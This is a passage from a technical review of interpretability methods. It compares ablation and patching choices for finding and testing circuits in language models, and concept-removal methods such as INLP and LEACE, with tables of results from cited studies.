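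The zero-ablation result fits the claim of low precision, but the mean-ablation result doesn't, because mean ablation is just as independent of the input and still picked out only relevant components. However, these single-task networks are an easy test, and their training lets components outside the circuit contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes but mean ablation keeps. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of zeroing might also mean that the networks don't follow the intended circuits perfectly.

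For *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network on the sentences about Mary and John and used it to compare three replacement values. They used the same search method for each value, a version of attribution patching that estimates each connection's effect from gradients with a formula like the one above. The table also shows the three cases in ordinary models where they tried all three values. For these cases, the score is a distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, averaged over circuits of many sizes.

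| Test | Better score | Mean | Optimal constant | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a known circuit | Higher | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 small, names | Lower | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | Lower | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, colour questions | Lower | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

On the known circuit, where a perfect score is 1, both constants did slightly better than counterfactual activations. The scores could be close even if ablation had much lower precision and patching much lower recall, because the measure combines both kinds of error. The differences are small and come from one network, so they are weak evidence that constants are better. But they show that counterfactual activations don't automatically do better when the right answer is known.

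The method used to estimate the effects mattered more than the choice of replacement activations. With counterfactual activations throughout, scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.81 depending on the search method. The lowest score came from patching each connection exactly instead of approximating its effect, and was worse than the 0.44 for a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because it was so slow that they used fewer examples, and because the effects of changing single connections may not predict the effect of changing many together.

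A more direct test of the claim about recall and precision would count missed and wrongly included connections separately for each replacement value. Even then, the search method could cause some of the misses. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks are very small, which can make gradient-based methods overlook real connections.

### A test that favours its own method

In *MIB*'s experiments on ordinary models, searching for circuits with counterfactual activations produced a smaller distance than searching with means in all 11 combinations of model and task where Mueller and colleagues tried both. This comparison may favor counterfactual activations because the test also uses them. It keeps the proposed circuit and replaces all activations outside it with those from the partner prompt. Mueller and colleagues expected circuits to do better when the search and the test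 used the same kind of replacement, and they did not repeat the scoring with means or optimal constants. According to *CircuitKIT*, changing the ablation used in such a test can reverse the ranking of search methods.

The test also can't penalise patching for missing components whose activations are the same on both inputs. Suppose a circuit for subject-verb agreement omits the verb detector. When the test replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from "The keys", the detector's activation stays at 5, so the circuit performs as well as if it had included the detector. A search with zeros that correctly included the detector would score no higher for it, and would have used some of its allowed connections to include it.

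Even with this advantage, counterfactual activations didn't do better in every comparison. *MIB* also has a score that rewards circuits for performing the task well, where higher is better. On the sentences about names, means scored 0.71 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B, while counterfactual activations scored 0.26 and 0.85. Counterfactual activations did better in the other nine cases.

Networks with built-in circuits avoid a biased answer key, but so far they are too simple to properly test the claim about precision. Ablation may disturb information belonging to other tasks, but each of these networks has only one task. Gupta and colleagues propose training networks that contain many circuits at once. Researchers could then ablate and patch every component, and count how many of the flagged components belonged to the task being studied and how many belonged only to another.

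Even single-task networks are hard to produce. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied Gupta and colleagues' training procedure to 30 more compiled programs, and only eight of the resulting networks passed its checks. The researchers know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for ordinary language models.

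## Does removing a single labelled concept do better?

Concept removal is a compromise between counterfactual patching and ablating a whole component. A researcher labels a sample of inputs by one property, such as grammatical number, and uses the labels to find the directions in activation space that encode it. They then remove those directions on every input and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. This requires labels but not contrast pairs, and it should disturb the network less than ablating a head or an MLP block.

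### A learned mask against toxic text

Labels can also pick out connections to cut, as in the study that Mueller and colleagues give as their example of a class-dependent intervention. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, divided GPT-2 small into 11,611 connections between components and gave each one a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The component at the receiving end gets

$$w\,v + (1 - w)\,\mu,$$

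where $v$ is the sending component's real output and $\mu$ is either zero or its average output. They trained the weights to keep the model's loss low on ordinary web text and raise it on toxic forum posts, with a penalty for every connection cut. After training, they rounded each weight to 0 or 1 and used the same mask on every input.

The mask with $\mu = 0$ cut only 12 connections. On toxic prompts, the average toxicity of the model's continuations fell by 28%, from 0.453 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the loss on ordinary text hardly changed (4.264 before, 4.280 after). Fine-tuning the whole model for the same goal reduced toxicity to 0.009, but it raised the loss on ordinary text that followed a toxic passage from 4.617 to 7.402. The mask raised that loss only to 4.623.

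### Iterative nullspace projection

To test whether a model uses a particular property, researchers edit activations instead of cutting connections. The best-known method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. For grammatical number it works as follows:

1. Collect activations from one layer and label each one singular or plural.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activation $x$. Its weights form a vector $w$, and it decides by the size of $w^\top x$.
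3. Subtract from every activation the part that lies along $w$:

$$Px = x - \frac{w^\top x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

4. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the commonest label.

Suppose $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and an activation is $(2, 1)$. The classifier's reading is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, so the projection subtracts $2 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has a reading of zero. Every other activation also has a reading of zero after the projection. The set of activations with a reading of zero is the classifier's nullspace.

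One round is seldom enough, because other directions also carry some information about number. For a property with more than two labels, each round removes one direction per label. Every new classifier sees only what the earlier rounds left, so the rounds remove directions at right angles to one another and their effects simply add up. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) writes the combined projection as

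$$P = I - (R_0 + R_1 + \dots + R_n),$$

where $I$ leaves an activation unchanged and $R_i$ keeps only the part along the directions from round $i$. INLP is therefore a zero ablation of a small component that the labels have picked out.

Removing a labelled concept eliminates only what a linear classifier can find. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of removal on word vectors to remove gender associations, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. Some of the linear signal can also remain after many rounds. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that 32 rounds of removing a correctness signal from Llama, Qwen and Mistral models lowered a detector's score from 0.91–0.94 to 0.72–0.75, where 0.5 is chance. RLACE, a method that trains a projection and a classifier against each other, lowered the score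 to chance.

### Amnesic probing

A probe may detect a property that the model never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore used INLP to remove properties from BERT's last layer and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. In the version below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before anything was removed.

As a control, Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions. If that did as much damage as removing the property, they concluded there was no evidence that the model used the property.

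| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy after INLP | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy and the end with 83%, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property mattered. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that match images with text. A classifier could identify a text's language at least 99% of the time, but removing that information changed how well the model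 found matching texts by at most 1.5 percentage points, no more than removing random directions did.

Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model after the removal and retrained its output layer. If only the labelled property was missing, this should have restored accuracy. Accuracy recovered for parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for syntactic role, so INLP had removed something else too.

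### Fewer directions, less damage

INLP removed hundreds of directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations. Two later methods need to remove far fewer. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces one of them, mean projection. Mean projection finds one direction per label, running from the average activation of inputs without that label to the average activation of inputs with it.

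The other method comes from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. They prove that linear classifiers can do no better than guessing exactly when every label has the same average activation. LEACE makes these averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x]).$$

$W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps the directions that correlate with the label after rescaling, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts only the deviation from the average, so it mean-ablates the labelled directions, whereas INLP zero-ablates them.

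*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment for three of the six properties. Each cell gives the accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions. The intact model scored 94.1%.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
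| Syntactic role | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than removing the property in two of three cases. With mean projection and LEACE, random removal did almost no damage, so the harm from removing the property is easy to distinguish from the effect of random removal.

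INLP's failure on the control is weaker evidence about BERT than it seems. For syntactic role, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' version of INLP needed 779 directions, and 779 random directions span all 768 dimensions, so the control deleted the whole activation. No removal can do more damage than that. INLP did slightly less damage, presumably because the directions it finds for different labels can overlap. A method that needs this many directions can't pass the control even if the model relies on the property.

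The size of the drop also depends on the method. After each of the three methods, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting syntactic roles was within three percentage points of guessing, but BERT's accuracy fell by 85 points with INLP and only 7 with LEACE. Much of the difference is probably because INLP damaged other information, although it may also have removed some nonlinear traces of syntactic role that LEACE left behind. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run on one model, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

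Belrose and colleagues found that the layer where a property seems to matter most depends on the method used to remove it. In their BERT experiment, INLP removed 360 dimensions to erase part-of-speech information and did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and did the most damage at layer 11.

They also removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of larger models. They fitted the removal one layer at a time, because each edit changes the activations in later layers. In LLaMA-7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random removal left it at 0.69. An older removal method, which doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 of a model that predicts from word frequency alone. A researcher with only the older method would therefore have overestimated the importance of part-of-speech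 information.

Even LEACE doesn't reliably erase classes missing from its labels. In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026), LEACE made languages in its training data much harder to identify, but a classifier still recognised other languages almost 100% of the time.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Amnesic probing evaluates a removal mainly by its effect on the model's output. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues instead examined the altered activation, using separate classifiers called validation probes.

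Completeness measures how far an intervention changes the property it aims at. Let $p$ be the validation probe's probabilities for the property's $k$ possible values after the intervention, and $p^*$ the probabilities that a perfect intervention would produce. For concept removal, $p^*$ gives every value the same probability, and

$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, p^*),$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, as in the selectivity formula given earlier. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 after a removal, the distance from an even split is 0.4 and completeness is $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. A counterfactual intervention tries to turn singular into plural, so $p^*$ gives "plural" a probability of 1, and the formula drops the factor $k/(k-1)$.

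Selectivity, $S$, measures how little a probe for some other property changes its answer. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low. An ordinary average would give an intervention that does nothing at least 0.5, because its selectivity is perfect.

Canby and colleagues tested BERT on Wikipedia sentences with the verb left blank, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The interventions were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") while preserving that of a non-subject noun just before the blank ("keys"). They used 40% of the sentences to train the interventions, another 40% to train the validation probes, and the rest for testing. For the validation probes, they chose sentences in which the two properties were unrelated, so that a probe for one couldn't rely on the other. On unaltered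 activations, the probes were right 99.4% of the time for the subject and 88.4% for the other noun.

They compared INLP and RLACE with four counterfactual methods. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but instead of deleting the part of an activation along each classifier's direction, it pushes the activation to the opposite side of the boundary. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack start from a nonlinear probe and follow its gradients to small changes that make it report the other number. These are the final-layer scores, with each method at its most reliable setting:

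| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, gradient-based | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, gradient-based | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, gradient-based | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

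The gradient-based methods changed the subject's number fairly thoroughly but also disturbed the other noun's number a great deal. They did better in earlier layers and were the most reliable methods up to layer 9. AlterRep led in the last three layers, and the two removal methods came last in nearly every layer.

### The reverse of the pattern for ablation

Concept removal was selective but incomplete, whereas whole-component ablation is usually described as having high recall and low precision. These findings are compatible because the interventions remove very different amounts. At the settings in the table, INLP deleted 8 of the 768 dimensions and RLACE deleted 33. Ablating the whole activation would replace all 768, removing all information about the subject's number along with everything else.

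Between these extremes, deleting more directions generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. When INLP removes 700 or more directions, as in amnesic probing, it is close to ablating the entire activation and has correspondingly large side effects.

However, completeness is an imperfect measure of how much information was removed, because a low score can mean either that information remains or only that the probe makes a confident prediction from an uninformative activation. Suppose a researcher replaces every activation with the same constant, which removes all information about the subject. If the probe still assigns a probability of 0.835 to singular, completeness is 0.33, the same as INLP's score.

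### Why removal scored so low

Canby and colleagues suggest that removal itself is the problem. A counterfactual intervention that changes a noun's number has a natural equivalent, such as "the boys with the keys". But English has no nouns without number, they argue, so no real sentence shows what an activation without number should look like.

Nouns like "sheep", which look the same in the singular and the plural, are almost an exception. A well-calibrated probe should be undecided about sentences with such a subject. If it is, comparing the activations from those sentences with the ones that INLP produces could be a useful check.

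Another possibility is that the validation probes misclassify altered activations because they were trained only on natural ones. Canby and colleagues raise this objection and attribute the problem to the lack of natural examples to learn from. In the probes' defence, BERT's output layer was also trained only on natural activations and might make errors on altered ones too, but its errors need not match those of a separately trained probe.

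The scoring also favours counterfactual methods because it doesn't penalise them for overshooting. AlterRep can push an activation far past the boundary, even to a value that no real sentence produces, and the probe will only assign a higher probability to the new grammatical number. A removal method has to make the probe assign equal probability to singular and plural, so an error in either direction lowers its score.

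Some of the shortfall seems to come from information that INLP and RLACE leave behind. Both methods remove linear information, but the main results use nonlinear validation probes. With linear probes, both methods scored higher on completeness and lower on selectivity.

A further obstacle arises when two properties tend to occur together. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that no edit can then hide one property completely from linear classifiers while preserving a linear signal of the other. Suppose an edit hides the subject's number both overall and among sentences whose other noun has the same number. Average activations then depend only on the other noun. Call them $m_1$ when it is singular and $m_0$ when it is plural. If the other noun is singular in a share $\pi_s$ of sentences with singular subjects and $\pi_p$ of those with plural subjects, the averages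 for singular and plural subjects differ by

$$(\pi_s - \pi_p)(m_1 - m_0).$$

The edit hides the subject's number overall only if this is zero. If the shares differ, it can be zero only when $m_1 = m_0$, which means the edit has also hidden the other noun's number. In Canby and colleagues' test sentences, the shares were about 86% and 71%, so a linear removal could not be both perfectly complete and perfectly selective. But the difference is modest, so this conflict probably explains little of the low completeness.

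He and colleagues found a stronger association in chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. After they used LEACE to remove the tube from the image embeddings, a classifier could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis, and the embeddings were less useful for diagnosis. Equalising the average embeddings of patients with and without a tube within each diagnosis instead restored most of that usefulness without making the tube much easier to detect.

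### Beyond BERT

Canby and colleagues studied one small model and two properties, each with two values. They measured selectivity only against the grammatical number of one neighbouring noun.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* applied the same measures to two other models, using sentences from the same collection. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlterRep scored 0.95 for completeness and 0.65 for selectivity, close to its result in BERT. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, it scored 1.00 for completeness but only 0.32 for selectivity, so a method's selectivity in one model doesn't reliably predict its selectivity in another. The comparison covered only counterfactual methods, so it doesn't show whether INLP and RLACE would be as selective, or as incomplete, in these models as in BERT.

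## Is there one correct replacement value?

Ablating a component tests whether a network depends on it. A researcher who proposes a circuit usually also claims that the circuit is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. To test this, the researcher keeps the circuit and replaces everything else. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on proteins, used zeros as the replacement and checked whether the circuit still gave the expected output.

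### Keeping only the circuit

The replacement value matters more in a keep-only test because it fills most of the network, so the researcher chooses all the activations outside the circuit.

Suppose the model's margin for "is" over "are" is a simple sum. On "The key", the circuit adds 5 and everything else subtracts 3, so the margin is 2 and the model predicts "is". On "The keys", the circuit subtracts 1 and everything else subtracts 6. The table shows the margin on "The key" after the researcher replaces either the circuit or everything else, with means taken over the two phrases.

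| Replacement | Circuit replaced | Everything else replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3 | 5 |
| Mean | −1 | 0.5 |
| Activations on "The keys" | −4 | −1 |

The model switches to "are" whichever value replaces the circuit, so the circuit is necessary by all three tests. The results for sufficiency depend on which value replaces the rest of the model. With zeros, the circuit favours "is" more strongly than the intact model does. With means, it barely favours "is", and with activations from "The keys", it favours "are".

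Researchers usually report a keep-only result as a share of the intact model's behaviour. The version in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also subtracts the score of a model in which everything is replaced:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the metric with only the circuit kept, $m(M)$ is the metric for the intact model, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the metric with nothing kept. In the example, means and activations from "The keys" now both give 67%, but zeros still give 250%. Subtracting the floor therefore removes some of the dependence on the replacement value, but not all of it.

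Real circuits can be just as sensitive to the replacement value. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests its circuits with activations from corrupted prompts. When it used mean activations instead, a circuit for completing Python documentation in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one for the same task in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The results were consistent with circuits becoming more sensitive as the test replaces more of the network's connections.

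### An early warning about published scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested several published circuits with small changes to the method. Their "resample ablation" takes activations from a prompt designed to lack the relevant information, not from an arbitrary input.

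For the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name when they replaced whole components with averages over three-name sentences. But they had defined the circuit as a set of connections, and when Miller and colleagues replaced connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%. A score can exceed 100% when the replaced parts normally lower the model's preference for the right name. Using activations from single three-name sentences instead of averages lowered the score, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole components.

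The score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the intact model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average preference by the model's gives 98%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of increase in the real data, where a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

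The effect of a mismatched replacement was clearest in a task where Pythia-2.8B has to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, so guessing gives 33%. When Miller and colleagues replaced every component with its mean, the model scored about 33%. When they used activations from a player of a different sport, both the model and the proposed circuit scored 0%, because the new activations pointed to a wrong sport. The 0% doesn't refute the original claim about the circuit, which was only about where the model recalls the fact.

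### Zero can be lenient or harsh

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) ran both kinds of test on a model with the GPT-2 small architecture. For each prediction, Oskin identified the neurons and attention channels that contributed most to the predicted token. The table shows how often replacing those components changed the prediction, and how often replacing everything else left it unchanged.

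| Replacement | Prediction changed without the circuit | Prediction survived with only the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Activation on a different input | 75% | 3% |

The third row is resample ablation in the usual sense, because the other input is not matched to the original. The choice of replacement changed the necessity result by seven points and the sufficiency result by thirty.

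Oskin distrusts the 33%. Most of what the model's components write opposes the token the model finally predicts. At the median, these opposing contributions were 20 times as large as the net contribution in favour. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes most of this opposition, so the predicted token can end up with a higher logit than in the intact model. The circuit then gets credit for a prediction that it made with little opposition.

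Even so, Oskin used zeros when searching for the smallest set of components that could produce each prediction at its own token position. The median set had eight of the model's 46,080 components. Oskin had already excluded the 12% of sampled predictions that survived with nothing kept at that position, and eight random components never worked on any of the 115 predictions tested. These controls partly answer the objection. Oskin also tried replacing the other components with a linear estimate of what they normally pass from layer to layer. A related search found a median of 18 components with this replacement and 16 with zeros. Small sufficient sets therefore exist with both replacements, but the comparison doesn't show that the same set works with both.

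Bayat Makou and colleagues found the reverse order of severity. They tested circuits for copying a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same five-word sequence. Using activations from a corrupted input as replacement values, the circuits' average accuracy ranged from 42% to 96% across models. It ranged from 14% to 68% with means, and fell below 0.4% with zeros in the three largest models.

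They call the first method resample ablation, but it is counterfactual patching because the corrupted input is paired with the original. The two inputs share their first 16 of 21 tokens, so patching leaves the activations at those positions unchanged, whereas zeroing alters activations at every position. The researchers had also used patching to find the circuits, which probably helped the circuits pass the same kind of test. Oskin's unrelated inputs preserved much less of the original context, so the two "resample" results are not comparable.

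The choice of which connections to ablate also affected accuracy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, rather than only the selected ones, accuracy under zero ablation in the three largest models rose from at most 0.5% to between 35% and 90%.

### Specialisation that depended on the replacement

The same study shows that the choice of replacement value can affect a scientific conclusion as well as a score. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for words in each of several frequency bands. They started with the connections common to all the circuits and added those found for only one band. If the added connections were specialised, they should have improved accuracy mainly on their own band. The table shows the gain on that band in percentage points, followed by the average gain on the others.

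| Model | Patching | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.2 / 9.9 | 11.5 / 9.9 | −11.5 / −12.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 30.4 / 28.2 | 40.1 / 38.6 | 12.7 / 12.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 / 43.4 | 36.1 / 29.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 51.3 / 48.5 | 42.7 / 35.8 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 / 73.3 | 14.1 / 9.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 |

With patching, the connections helped their own band slightly more in all five models, and the difference was statistically significant in each. With mean replacement, the difference was not significant in any model, and with zeros it almost disappeared. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from the patched activations rather than from real specialisation.

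The comparison is weaker evidence against specialisation than it seems. In the three largest models, the advantage under mean ablation was two to four times as large as under patching, though not significant. When the researchers added a band of very rare words, in a test they treat as exploratory, the advantage passed the usual significance threshold in two models. Zero ablation can't resolve the question for the largest models because they got almost every answer wrong under it. The patching results are better evidence against specialisation, because the supposedly specialised connections helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own.

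### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson think the canonical choice is the constant that harms the model's performance least. They define a component's importance by how well the model could have performed without it, so they count any extra damage from another total ablation as spoofing.

Their argument also applies to sufficiency. In GPT-2 XL, they replaced the last-token output of every attention layer after a chosen point with optimised constants, so the last position could receive no further information from earlier words. When that point was about layer 35 or later, the predictions hardly changed (a KL divergence below 0.01), so by then the last position already held nearly all the information needed for the prediction. A less suitable replacement might have disrupted the later layers and hidden this.

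The optimal constant is unique only for a given set of inputs and a given loss. If every prompt in the set calls for a name, the constant can carry the information that a name comes next to later layers, so the circuit in a keep-only test doesn't have to compute it. The constants also depend on which circuit the researcher keeps. Li and Janson couldn't use optimal ablation with search methods that evaluate thousands of candidate circuits one connection at a time, because each candidate would need its own constants.

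### Used or needed?

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) treats a component as unimportant for a task if its activation carries no relevant information about the particular input, even though the network may still rely on the activation having its usual range of values. Replacing the activation with one from a random other input tests this, because it preserves the usual range and breaks the link with the current input.

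The method also tests claims about components inside a circuit. If a head carries only grammatical number, replacing its activation on "The key" with its activation on "The dog" should not affect performance, since both nouns are singular. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that a hypothesis permits, often several layers deep, and measures how much of the performance remains. In a small model that judges whether brackets are balanced, the swaps permitted by a general hypothesis about three heads preserved 93% of the performance. Adding two more detailed claims about how those heads work lowered this to 72%, which suggests the details were partly wrong.

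The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives two examples of how replacing a component's value with a constant can mislead. Suppose a model predicts a quantity and happens to give larger answers when an irrelevant component is set to its mean, a value it never naturally takes. Mean ablation will then make the component look useful on inputs where the model's prediction is too high, and harmful where it is too low. In the other example, a model trained with dropout normally uses components 1 and 2 but switches to component 3 when component 2 is zero. Zeroing component 2 therefore does little harm, which makes the component appear irrelevant. Resampling it lowers performance because the model still uses its signal, which is now wrong.

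Both results in the dropout example are correct, because the model uses component 2 but doesn't need it. Resampling detects that the model uses the component, while the least harmful constant measures how much the model needs it. The same distinction explains why Li and Janson treat confident wrong answers as spoofing, while Redwood Research treats them as evidence.

The *Causal scrubbing* appendix compares the damage with a baseline, the loss from shuffling the model's answers among the inputs, which is higher than the loss of an uninformed but cautious guess. In the earlier example of a component that outputs 11 or 9, shuffling and resampling both give a loss of 1.127, so by this measure the component explains all of the model's performance, while by Li and Janson's measure 43% of the gap is spoofing. Redwood Research wants to explain why the model makes the guesses it does, including how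 confident they are, whereas Li and Janson want to know how well it could do without the information.

Resampling is a demanding test in practice. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models with few nonzero weights and tests their circuits with mean ablation. The circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, and in early experiments, replacing the means with activations sampled from the whole training distribution made the test much harder. Activation patching, which takes its replacement values from matched prompts, made good scores easy to get but produced less complete circuits, as one would expect if the matched prompts supplied part of the computation.

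### A choice that helps define the task

Miller and colleagues doubt that a set of prompts has a single best circuit. They give the example of the compiled networks, where zeroing finds connections that carry only position information, but patching in values from another list misses them.

Conmy and colleagues had counted such connections as part of the true circuit, which helps explain why searches with corrupted inputs scored badly. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit to include only the connections that patching requires, three search methods recovered the circuits in both compiled networks perfectly. Patching still misses the handling of positions, so only the zero-ablation circuit captures the whole program.

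They apply the same reasoning to the sentences about Mary and John. Researchers should use zeros if they want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and means over suitable prompts if they take that decision for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name. This position explains much of the disagreement between studies, but it also implies that a replacement that merely breaks the network "defines a task", which may interest nobody. Researchers still need to check for spoofing after choosing their question.

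Zero is the right replacement value for measuring what happens when a component is absent. An engineer who deletes attention heads to reduce a model's compute leaves zeros in place of the heads' outputs. If later layers respond badly, the damage is a real effect of deletion, not an artefact of the experiment. Nadaf also recommends zero ablation when no contrast pair is available, but the reason is convenience, and the result still measures the effect of deletion.

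### Matching the intervention to the question

The same choices apply to a keep-only test. A study that uses one should also report the score with nothing kept, the scores of random circuits of the same size, and the spread across prompts. If its conclusion is meant to hold for more than one background, the study should test the same circuit on each.

| Question | Intervention | What to report |
|---|---|---|
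| Can the part be deleted? | Zero ablation | Damage to other tasks, a matched random control, and whether a constant such as the mean prevents the damage |
| Does the network use the part's information? | Resample ablation | The set of inputs drawn from, the number of draws, and whether the draws share a template or token positions with the test input |
| How much does the network need that information? | Optimal ablation, or mean ablation as an upper limit on the loss | The inputs and loss used to choose the constant, and the result on separate test inputs |
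| Does the part carry a given distinction? | Counterfactual patching | The pairs, what they have in common, the direction of the patch, and the metric |
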